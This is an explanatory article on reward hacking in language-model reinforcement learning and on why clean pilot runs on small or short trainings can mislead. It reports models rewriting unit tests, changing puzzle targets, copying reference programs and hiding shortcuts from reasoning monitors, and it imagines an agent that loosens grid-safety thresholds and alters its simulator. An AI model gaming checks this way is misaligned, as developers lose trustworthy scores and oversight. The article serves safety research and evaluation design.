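# False reassurance from reward hacking tests on small models and short training runs

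## What a pilot run tests, and the terms used

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is usually a proxy for something harder to measure, and a model can sometimes raise it without doing the real task, which researchers call reward hacking. Because a full training run is expensive, developers commonly test the scoring rule first on a smaller model or for a shorter time (a pilot run), and start the full run if they see no problems. The model in the full run may then exploit a flaw in the scoring rule that the pilot model never exploited.

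*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a coding task on which this can happen. One Python file contains some numbers, a target and a blank, which the model should fill with an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. A second file contains the test that checks the expression. The model returns both files and is rewarded if the test passes. It can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, but also by rewriting the test so that anything passes or by changing the target to an easier one. Given 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, one trained model answered 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 and changed the target to 175.

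Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open-weight models directly on this reward. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a coding model with about three billion parameters (the network's adjustable weights), got better at the puzzle but did not learn to exploit the loophole. The larger Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did. Anyone who had piloted the reward on the 3B model would have wrongly concluded that the 7B model would not exploit the loophole either.

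This pair is limited evidence, because the order reversed among the general-purpose Instruct versions of the same models, where the 3B model hacked and the 7B did not. The models also differed in more than size, since training changed every weight in the 3B models but only a small set of added weights in the 7B ones. The plainest form of the failure is overwriting the test file, which some frontier models have also done. The 7B Instruct model did this only after seeding, which means giving a model examples of an exploit before reinforcement learning begins. It was first fine-tuned on solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated. After reinforcement learning, it cheated on 96% of problems when it gave its most probable answer, almost always by rewriting the test.

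### The training loop and its two rewards

The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that turns inputs into text or actions. At each step, the trainer draws a batch of tasks, and the policy makes one or more complete attempts at each. Each attempt, called a rollout, receives a reward. An update then changes the model's weights to make high-reward rollouts more probable. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used batches of 48 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, or 768 rollouts per batch.

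Two update rules recur in the experiments. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. It then makes actions that did better than the prediction more likely and actions that did worse less likely. It limits the size of each change so that no single batch changes the policy too much.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) doesn't use a critic. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, again within a limit.

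Dividing by the standard deviation can give a rare exploit a large advantage. In a group of 16 rollouts where a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, if eight rollouts pass, each of them has an advantage of about 1. If only one passes, its advantage is nearly 4, and if that rollout cheated, cheating is the only behavior reinforced. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

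The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, and the true reward measures what the designer wants. In Countdown-Code, the proxy is 1 when the test file passes, the true reward is 1 when the expression solves the original puzzle, and a hack is any rollout with a proxy of 1 and a true reward of 0. Few practical tasks allow this comparison, because a developer who could easily compute the true reward would train on it. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a reward misspecified when it ranks outputs differently from the true objective. A misspecified reward can go unexploited for a long time, because the policy has to produce outputs on which the two rankings differ, and produce them often enough for training to reinforce them.

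The two main types of proxy are reward models and programmatic verifiers. A reward model is a neural network trained on choices between pairs of answers, made by people or another AI system, to score new answers. A programmatic verifier is ordinary code, such as a set of unit tests or a checker for mathematical answers. As Wang and colleagues describe, reward models give higher scores to whatever traits accompanied approval in their training data, including length and an authoritative tone, and a policy can produce those traits without the quality that used to come with them. A verifier doesn't have these learned biases, but it typically checks only the final result and not how the model got there, and a policy with access to the verifier's files may alter the check itself.

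Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hack and when hacking begins, so hack rates and onset steps from different papers are not directly comparable. When Khalifa and colleagues moved on to ordinary programming problems, they did not count a program as a hack merely because it passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones, since honest bugs can cause that too. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, count any program that scores at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, a study of when hacking takes over, count tampering with the tests as a hack even if the submitted solution works. Onset is the training step at which exploits pass a stated share of rollouts. Deng and colleagues set that share at half, while Beigi and colleagues set it at a quarter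 in two consecutive evaluations.

### Where a pilot is smaller than the full run

Khatri and colleagues tried design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, tested combinations at 16,000, and then trained one model for 100,000. All of these runs used a model with eight billion parameters, so the pilots were smaller only in training time. Some methods that looked better at low compute turned out worse at high compute, but for stable methods, a curve fitted to the early part of a run predicted the later pass rate well. However, the pass rate is the share of answers that the checker accepts, so the curve forecasts proxy reward. The forecast would look just as accurate if the later gains came from fooling the checker.

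A pilot run has less optimization power than a full run. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) defines optimization power as the effective search space of policies open to the training process, which depends on model size, training steps, the actions available and the quality of the observations. In the paper's traffic simulation, for instance, only larger policies raised average speed by stopping cars from merging. For language models, optimization power also depends on a few other factors.

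**Parameters.** A small model may lack the skill to find an exploit or to carry it out without breaking something. The Coder pair above fits this pattern. The opposite also happens. *Kevin* (2025) trained models to write fast programs for graphics processors, and its early 7B model frequently copied the reference program instead of writing its own. The model could seldom produce a correct program, so the copies were probably the only rollouts that earned reward, and the updates reinforced them, as the arithmetic for GRPO suggests. The researchers moved to a 32B model, which still hacked at times, but more subtly, by rewriting the trivial operations and leaving the compute-heavy ones untouched. A smaller policy is thus worse at exploiting, which tends to lower the hack rate, but also worse at the honest task, which tends to raise it.

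**Training steps.** An exploit can appear at a later training step than the pilot reaches. Beigi and colleagues trained a 14B coding model on tests with known loopholes. Its pass rate on the complete tests rose to 0.49 near step 100 and later fell to 0.12, while its pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 0.86. A pilot that stopped at step 100 would have ended with the true reward near its peak, before sustained hacking began around step 164.

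**Rollouts per prompt.** Updates can only reinforce what the policy has sampled. An exploit that turns up in one rollout in a hundred has about a 15% chance of appearing in a group of 16, and about a 47% chance in a group of 64. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs on programming problems, with between 16 and 64 rollouts per prompt, and found that larger groups can bring the onset of hacking forward. They also found that counting exploits before training is a poor substitute for the run, because a policy that hacked more often at the start could take longer to reach onset than one that hardly hacked. Learning rate and prompt order shifted the onset too, so a pilot of the right size can still mislead if either differs from the full run.

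**Variety of tasks.** Pilots often use a narrow or easy set of problems because it gives quick results. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained policies against language models that judged mathematical answers, and exploitation occurred only on hard prompts. An accepted exploit on a hard prompt received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on an easy one, where honest answers compete with it. The type of task can matter as much as its difficulty. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gave 17 finished models 38 tasks each, with no instruction to cheat. The models hacked 30.5% of their attempts at research-pipeline tasks and 2.9% of their attempts at task-specific ones. Within that suite, task structure explained far more of the variation than the choice of model. Because the models were already trained, these figures do not describe how a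 policy learns to hack, but they make it hard to generalize a clean result from one family of tasks to another.

Some exploits depend on the policy having a particular tool or permission. In Countdown-Code, a policy can rewrite the test because it returns the test file along with its solution. If it returned only the expression, it could not do this. A pilot that uses a stripped-down interface because it is quicker to build will therefore lack a loophole that is still present in the full run.

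**Episode length.** A longer attempt gives a model more chances to fail and try a different route. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that evaluations meant for shorter tasks may miss failures of models that work on their own for long periods.

### Best-of-n and KL divergence

Developers can also apply optimization without training anything. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n answers from a fixed policy and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. Raising n strengthens the selection, so developers can use best-of-n to see the effect of optimizing harder for the proxy reward, and doing so takes little compute.

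To compare degrees of pressure, researchers often measure how far the new policy π has moved from the initial policy π₀, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that π gives, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favours answers that π₀ rarely gave.

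For best-of-n the literature uses a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from the answers' ranks. Let u be the fraction of the initial policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to calculate the divergence in their experiments. It is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, so sixty times as many samples add only about 4 nats.

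The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula gives an upper bound on the true divergence. Its simplest example where the formula is not exact is a policy with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n can at most always give the good answer, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long texts, where each exact answer is very improbable, the bound is close to the true divergence as long as n is not too large.

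A more serious limit is that KL divergence can't be used to compare how strongly different methods optimize. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to have the same effect on the reward. They also point out that a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. A best-of-n pilot at 6 nats and a reinforcement learning run that stops at 6 nats therefore don't optimize the proxy equally hard.

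### Two claims that a clean pilot is taken to support

Developers who see no exploit in a pilot tend to conclude, often at the same time, that the policy did not exploit the reward and that the reward is safe to optimize at scale.

"This policy did not exploit the reward" is a claim about rollouts that already exist. Anyone who can measure the true reward or read the transcripts can check it, but a hack rate of zero is not enough to establish it. Khalifa and colleagues note that a model that fails every test also has a hack rate of zero when the rate is calculated over all its attempts, even though it has shown no resistance to hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, lists what a report on hacking should state: the unit of analysis, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, the rule used to judge whether a behaviour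 was an exploit, and whether the behaviour persisted after the loophole was closed.

"This reward is safe to optimize at scale" is a claim about every policy the full run might reach, most of which have not yet produced any rollouts to read. Inferring this from a clean pilot requires assuming that the full run will find no exploit that the pilot's weaker search missed, and the pilot gives no direct evidence for that assumption. In Countdown-Code, the 3B Coder model's results supported a claim about that model's own behavior, but the 7B Coder model's results on the same reward and puzzles showed that the reward was not safe to optimize at scale.

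Finding an exploit is much stronger evidence than finding none, because one confirmed exploit, in a policy of any size, proves that the reward has a loophole. When the 3B Instruct model began to change its targets, it exposed a flaw that the 7B Instruct model could equally have exploited, although the 7B never did when trained directly on the same reward.

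## Theory: why a flawed reward can look sound under weak optimization

Finding one exploit is stronger evidence than finding none because of what it means for a reward to be hackable. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J_proxy(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy π earns and J_true(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable over a set of policies Π if Π contains two policies, π and π′, such that

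J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable over a set of policies Π if Π contains policies π and π′ such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If Π contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and no training method that stays inside Π can raise one while lowering the other.

Whether a reward is hackable under this definition depends on the policy set Π. Adding policies to Π can introduce a harmful switch but can't remove one. A reward that is hackable over a small model's policies is therefore hackable over any larger set that includes them, but a reward that is unhackable over the small set may be hackable over the larger one.

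Suppose a model faces 100 coding puzzles, its proxy reward is the share of tests passed, and training can lead to three policies:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Honest solver | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Test rewriter | 1.0 | 0.0 |

A small model that can't edit the test file without breaking it has only the first two policies. The proxy and true rewards agree on both policies, so they are unhackable over that set. With the same reward function, a larger model has all three policies, and switching from the honest solver to the test rewriter raises the proxy reward from 0.6 to 1.0 while the true reward falls from 0.6 to 0.

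Finer control can enlarge the set of available policies, just as skill does. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, with a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it, these rewards are unhackable, because any gain in proxy reward requires cleaning at least one more counted room, which makes up for skipping the kitchen. The rewards become hackable if the robot can clean a room with some probability. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning only the attic half the time earns an average of 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward but halves the true reward.

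Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every small adjustment to its action probabilities. Over such a set, a proxy that isn't constant can be unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions never rank two points in opposite orders anywhere in a region with volume, they must increase in the same direction. The theorem still applies when the set is restricted to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, since that set also contains an open set.

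For any finite set of policies whose visit frequencies don't all lie on one line, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added the condition on visit frequencies, which the original statement of this result lacked. Without it, the result fails for a set of only two policies, because a proxy that ranks them correctly is equivalent to the true reward, one that ties them is constant over the set, and one that reverses them is hackable. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, so the one a developer has written may still be hackable.

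Language models fall between these cases. A network has far fewer weights than there are texts to assign probabilities to, so the policies it can represent form an infinite set that contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues give one such set in which a proxy is unhackable and another in which the same proxy is hackable, but they give no general rule for sets of this kind.

They also stress that a hackable reward may never be hacked, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we can't tell from hackability alone whether the trained policy is good or bad. Skalse and colleagues' most relevant remark for pilots is about simple behaviours with high true reward and low proxy reward. Training may reach these behaviours early, which leads developers to trust the proxy, and then abandon them for something that earns more proxy reward. The honest solver in the table is an example.

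### Why early gains are shared

To see when training moves from a better policy to a worse one, we need a model of the path it takes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives one for environments with finitely many states and actions. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They describe each policy by its state-action frequencies. For a state s and an action a, the frequency is

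η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(the policy is in s and takes a at time t)

where the sum runs over all times t and γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. A policy's average reward is the sum of η(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in these frequencies. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, and its corners are policies that never randomize. With two states and two actions there are four frequencies, but the polytope is a flat, two-dimensional figure.

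Each reward is then a direction in this space. Karwowski and colleagues project the proxy and the true reward onto the space that the polytope spans and measure the angle between them. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically, and a larger angle means more disagreement.

The analysis assumes that training roughly follows steepest ascent, moving in whichever available direction raises the proxy fastest. From a starting point inside the polytope, the path can follow the proxy's own direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, each of these steps also raises the true reward, in proportion to the cosine of that angle. Early training therefore improves both rewards even when the proxy is poor.

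The path eventually reaches a face of the polytope and has to follow it. The direction along the face that most increases the proxy may lower the true reward. If the angle between the two rewards is 60° and both are scaled to length 1, each unit of distance inside the polytope adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true reward. If a face then turns the path another 60° away from the true reward, each further unit adds 0.5 to the proxy and subtracts 0.5 from the true reward. A pilot that ended before the turn would record steady gains in both.

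Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance falls along the path of steepest ascent. They use this to decide when to stop. Suppose the developer knows that the true reward lies within some angle θ of the proxy. A path heading at an angle φ to the proxy's direction gains cos φ per unit of distance. Once φ + θ exceeds 90°, at least one of the possible true rewards is falling, and this is the same as cos φ being less than sin θ. Training should therefore stop at the first step where

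(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the projected proxy)

In the 60° example, the gain drops from 1 to 0.5, which is below sin 60° ≈ 0.87, so training stops at the face.

The guarantee requires θ to be at least as large as the real angle. Otherwise, the rule may offer no protection. The claim that the rule picks the best stopping point in the worst case also assumes that the gain per distance keeps decreasing. If it doesn't, the rule only stops too early. In large environments, estimating the frequencies from rollouts can take a lot of compute and give noisy results.

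Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory on small grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped environments, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. With the stopping rule, the true reward never fell, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3% figure can't be applied to rewards that people design, but the experiments show that a flawed proxy often causes no decline even under full optimization.

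For a developer with only a pilot, θ is the hardest quantity to estimate because it depends on the whole polytope, including corners that correspond to exploits nobody has found. The developer could estimate the angle by measuring both rewards on the pilot's policies, but an exploit that none of those policies used would not affect the estimate. Applying the stopping rule therefore requires already knowing much of what the pilot was meant to show.

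### When continued optimization must do harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which harm is certain if optimization goes on long enough. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but the proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs.

Their theorem has two conditions. First, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set, which roughly means that any large enough change to the world is either infeasible or brings utility below u. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. If both hold, fully optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below u, whatever the optimization algorithm. Diminishing returns are a natural way to meet the first condition.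 For example, it holds when utility and resource costs both add up across attributes, each attribute's marginal cost stays above some positive minimum, and the utility gained per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a utility of 16. Shifting resources to revenue and engagement until all four equal 5 raises the proxy from 2 to 10 and utility to 20. Shifting the remaining resources from diversity and well-being, split evenly between revenue and engagement, raises the proxy to about 14.1 but lowers utility to the same value, below its starting point.

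Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the early gains can be real. If the proxy contains the attributes that matter most at the start, and the optimizer sacrifices other attributes only to improve those in the proxy, then utility rises along with the proxy within some neighbourhood of the starting state. The guarantee doesn't hold outside that neighbourhood, so both theorems can apply to the same proxy, and optimizing it can help at first but do harm in the end.

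Developers often try to keep a policy close to its starting point by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the initial policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In the paper, the proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error.

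If the initial policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target average score and any positive KL limit, some policy exceeds the target within the limit. Such a policy can be built by moving a little probability onto extreme scores. If scores follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, giving scores above 1,000 a total probability of one in a thousand raises the average by about 1.5, at a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats. Giving scores above a million a total probability of one in a million raises the average by the same amount, at a KL divergence of only about 0.00003 nats. When true utility, V, is light-tailed, its average under such policies approaches a value no higher than the initial policy's. A full run may therefore be unsafe even when held to the same KL divergence as a clean pilot.

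Unlike this part of the theory, the reassuring part requires X and V to be independent. If X and V are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution, weakening the KL penalty increases true utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample for dependent errors, modeling optimization as selection for high proxy scores. In it, V follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is large only when V lies between −1 and 1. The highest proxy scores then come mostly from mediocre answers with large errors, so average utility returns to zero as the selection threshold rises.

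El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimizing is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent, and conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. The counterexample from Kwa and colleagues is less optimistic, so light tails alone seem a weak basis for trusting a reward.

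Kwa and colleagues prove that harmful policies exist but don't claim that training will find them. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, and a search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing extreme enough to exploit easily, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. A pass-or-fail test can't have a heavy tail because its score has a maximum, but a policy can still earn that maximum by rewriting the test.

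### Gradual divergence and discovery

Two mechanisms can make the true reward fall after a good start. In gradual divergence, further optimization brings both gains and losses in true reward, and the losses eventually exceed the gains. In discovery, the exploit has no noticeable effect until the policy becomes able to find it.

In the recommendation example, proxy reward and utility diverge gradually. At the start, each extra unit of proxy reward adds about 0.86 units of utility. By the time revenue and engagement have risen to 3 each, it adds only 0.53, and at 5 it adds nothing. In a pilot that stopped at 3, proxy reward and utility would both still be rising, but a developer who could measure utility would see the gains shrinking and could estimate where they end. Researchers rely on a similar regularity when they fit curves to learned reward models.

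The three coding policies can illustrate discovery. Suppose the model initially behaves like the starting policy on 90% of attempts and like the honest solver on nearly all the rest, and rewrites the test once in a million attempts. Optimizing with strength λ multiplies each behaviour's probability by e^(λ × proxy reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This gives the best balance between proxy reward and KL divergence from the initial model when the reward has weight λ.

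| λ | Attempts that rewrite the test | Proxy reward | True reward | True reward if rewriting is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 2.9% | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 62% | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

A pilot that ended at λ = 10 would produce the same results, to two decimal places, whether or not the model could rewrite the test. The returns would not have started to shrink either, because nearly all the improvement up to that point comes from honest solving. The only sign of trouble would be an exploit in roughly one attempt in 2,000, and spotting it would depend on how many attempts someone checked.

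The change can be more abrupt in real training than in this calculation. In the formula, the exploit's probability rises from the beginning, but a training run can't directly reinforce a behaviour it never samples. The turning point in the calculation also depends only on λ, the rewards and the starting probabilities, whereas in the runs Deng and colleagues recorded, onset also depended on the training settings.

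The theorems about training paths mostly concern gradual divergence between the proxy and the true reward, rather than the late discovery of an exploit. Karwowski and colleagues assume that training already has access to every direction in the polytope, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's early gains come from continuous trade-offs near the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about eventual harm requires only that the optimizer reach the proxy's maximum. It therefore applies whether the exploit was available all along or appeared late, but it doesn't predict when the harm will occur. Skalse and colleagues' definition also covers both mechanisms, but it doesn't describe a training path. The heavy-tailed result from Kwa and colleagues comes closest to describing discovery, since the damage comes from outputs that the initial policy almost never produces, but it doesn't predict when training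 will find them.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that a perfect optimizer falls below a safety threshold unless the proxy encodes an enormous amount of information about the true reward. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because causing serious damage takes competence. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted. A very capable one could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

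The proof assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one outcome gives no information about another's. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption only for groups of outcomes with identical rewards. They also prove Goldilocks' Law, their name for the result that some proxy beats uninformed behaviour at some limited optimization strength, however little information the designer can convey. The theorem doesn't identify that strength for a given proxy, so a developer can't use it to tell how far optimization can safely go beyond the pilot.

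*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proposes a bound that would cover both mechanisms. It defines hacking capacity as the most that the proxy can overestimate the true reward among the policies available at a given budget. If the error has a known ceiling at each distance from the initial policy, hacking capacity can't exceed the ceiling at the greatest distance those policies can reach. This bound holds whichever of those policies the optimizer finds. But applying it to a full run requires a ceiling on errors at distances the pilot never reached.

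A smooth early curve therefore gives evidence about gradual divergence, where early gains and later losses come from the same trade-off, but not about discovery, because a behaviour that later dominates can contribute almost nothing to the early averages. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, true reward either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once as a single optimization parameter increases. Even under those conditions, a curve that has only risen so far could still turn later.

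How often each mechanism occurs is uncertain. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) classified hacking in reinforcement learning agents as emerging gradually in 67% of cases, suddenly in 24% and intermittently in 9%. With one training algorithm that explores aggressively, 34% of cases were sudden. The shape of the onset is weak evidence about the mechanism, since a policy can discover an exploit and then adopt it slowly. The figures also leave out exploits that no agent found before training ended.

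*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments that used rewards with specific biases. The policy learned to exploit the bias in most settings, but not in two runs. One of these runs used a reward that favored a polite closing tone in instruction-following tasks, and the other used a reward that favored rigid formatting in answers to medical questions. In both runs, the biased and clean rewards stayed fairly close throughout. The researchers suspect that the policy rarely produced these styles by chance and would have needed much longer training to find them, but they left testing this to future work.

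## Statistics: what a pilot with no observed exploit can rule out

How rare an exploit can be and still turn up in a pilot is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the probability that one rollout contains an exploit. If p stays fixed and the rollouts are independent, each of them is free of exploits with probability 1 − p, and the chance that N rollouts contain none is

(1 − p)ᴺ

For small p this is close to e^(−pN). The largest p that a clean pilot leaves plausible comes from setting the chance to 5%:

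(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

If none of N samples contains an exploit, 3/N is a 95% upper bound on the exploit rate p, because any higher rate would have produced at least one exploit with more than 95% probability. This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications, and gave it for samples of more than 30.

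A pilot of 100 steps with 128 rollouts each, the size of the small-model runs in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), produces 12,800 rollouts. If none contains an exploit, the upper bound on the exploit rate is 3/12,800, or about 0.023%. Suppose the full run will draw 10 million rollouts.

| Exploit rate p | Chance that the pilot contains one | Expected number in the full run at a fixed p |
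|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 72% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.3% | 10 |

The pilot is good evidence against an exploit that the policy uses once in 1,000 attempts. It would probably miss one used once in 100,000 attempts, which should occur about 100 times in the full run even before learning amplifies it. Prime Intellect found that training can amplify behaviours that start out very rare. A rate equal to the bound would produce about 2,300 exploits in the full run.

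Doubling the size of a clean pilot only halves the exploit rate it can rule out. A 95% chance of catching the 1-in-100,000 exploit takes about 300,000 rollouts, or 23 times the original pilot. Showing with 95% confidence that the expected number of exploits in the full run is below one requires showing that p is below 1 in 10 million, which takes 30 million clean rollouts. That is three times the full run, and the ratio is the same for a full run of any length. Measuring a rate takes even more rollouts than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes 10 million samples.

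### Why the bound is weaker than it looks

The calculation assumes independent rollouts, a detector that catches every exploit and a constant p. A pilot usually violates all three assumptions.

With a method like GRPO, the 128 rollouts in each step might come from 8 prompts with 16 rollouts each, so the pilot covers at most 800 prompts. If an exploit works only on some prompts, 16 attempts at one prompt give less information than single attempts at 16 prompts. In the extreme case, the exploit works on one prompt in 100,000 and the policy uses it in every rollout on such a prompt. The average rate is still 1 in 100,000 rollouts, but the pilot's chance of containing the exploit drops from 12% to 0.8%.

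Model failures do cluster like this in at least one setting. For each of several maths word problems, Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 variants by changing names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of the failures of the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b came from variants containing the fraction 2/7. These were ordinary mistakes, but an exploit that depends on some detail of the task could be just as concentrated.

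The usual correction divides N by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of rollouts per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 16 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.5, so the 12,800 rollouts are equivalent to about 5,120 independent ones and the bound rises to 0.059%. If ρ = 1, the effective sample size is just the 800 prompts and the bound is 0.38%. Kaur (2026) warns in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that this correction is only approximate for zero counts, and recommends modelling the correlation directly, for example with a beta-binomial distribution, which gives each prompt its own rate. At ρ = 0.1, that model gives a bound of about 0.039%.

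The correlation can be much stronger than 0.1. *evalci* (2026), a paper introducing a software library for comparing evaluations, cites a result from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for repeated samples of the same question. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having one-ninth as many samples, which would put the pilot's bound at about 0.21%.

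Published reports often lack the numbers for such a correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. It sampled five responses per prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

Each subgroup also needs its own bound, because its n is smaller. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* makes this point about age groups and sexes in drug trials. If only 640 of the pilot's rollouts gave the policy access to files, the bound on the rate of file tampering in such rollouts is 3/640, or 0.47%.

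*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever they report a zero count. If a detector catches a share s of exploits, the pilot bounds only the rate of detected exploits, s × p, so the bound on p becomes 3/(sN). A detector that catches half of all exploits doubles the pilot's bound to 0.047%, and one that catches a tenth raises it to 0.23%. The pilot gives no bound on any type of exploit that the detector always misses.

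Some exploits are hard to catch by reading what the model writes. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes implicit reward hacking, in which the model's written reasoning looks like a plausible solution but hides the shortcut that produced the answer, so a monitor that relies on the reasoning would miss it.

A developer can estimate s by running the detector on known exploits. If it catches all 30 exploits in a test set, the same rule of three gives 95% confidence that it catches at least about 90% of exploits like those. This bound may not apply to exploits that nobody thought of, since they may be quite different from the ones in the test set.

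The third assumption fails because the policy changes at every step. If pₜ is the exploit rate at step t, the chance of a clean pilot is roughly e^(−128 × Σpₜ), so a clean result puts an upper bound on the average rate over the 100 steps. The rate at the end matters more, because the full run will continue past that point, but fewer rollouts measure it. The last ten steps contain 1,280 rollouts, which give a bound of 0.23%, and the last step alone gives a bound of 2.3%.

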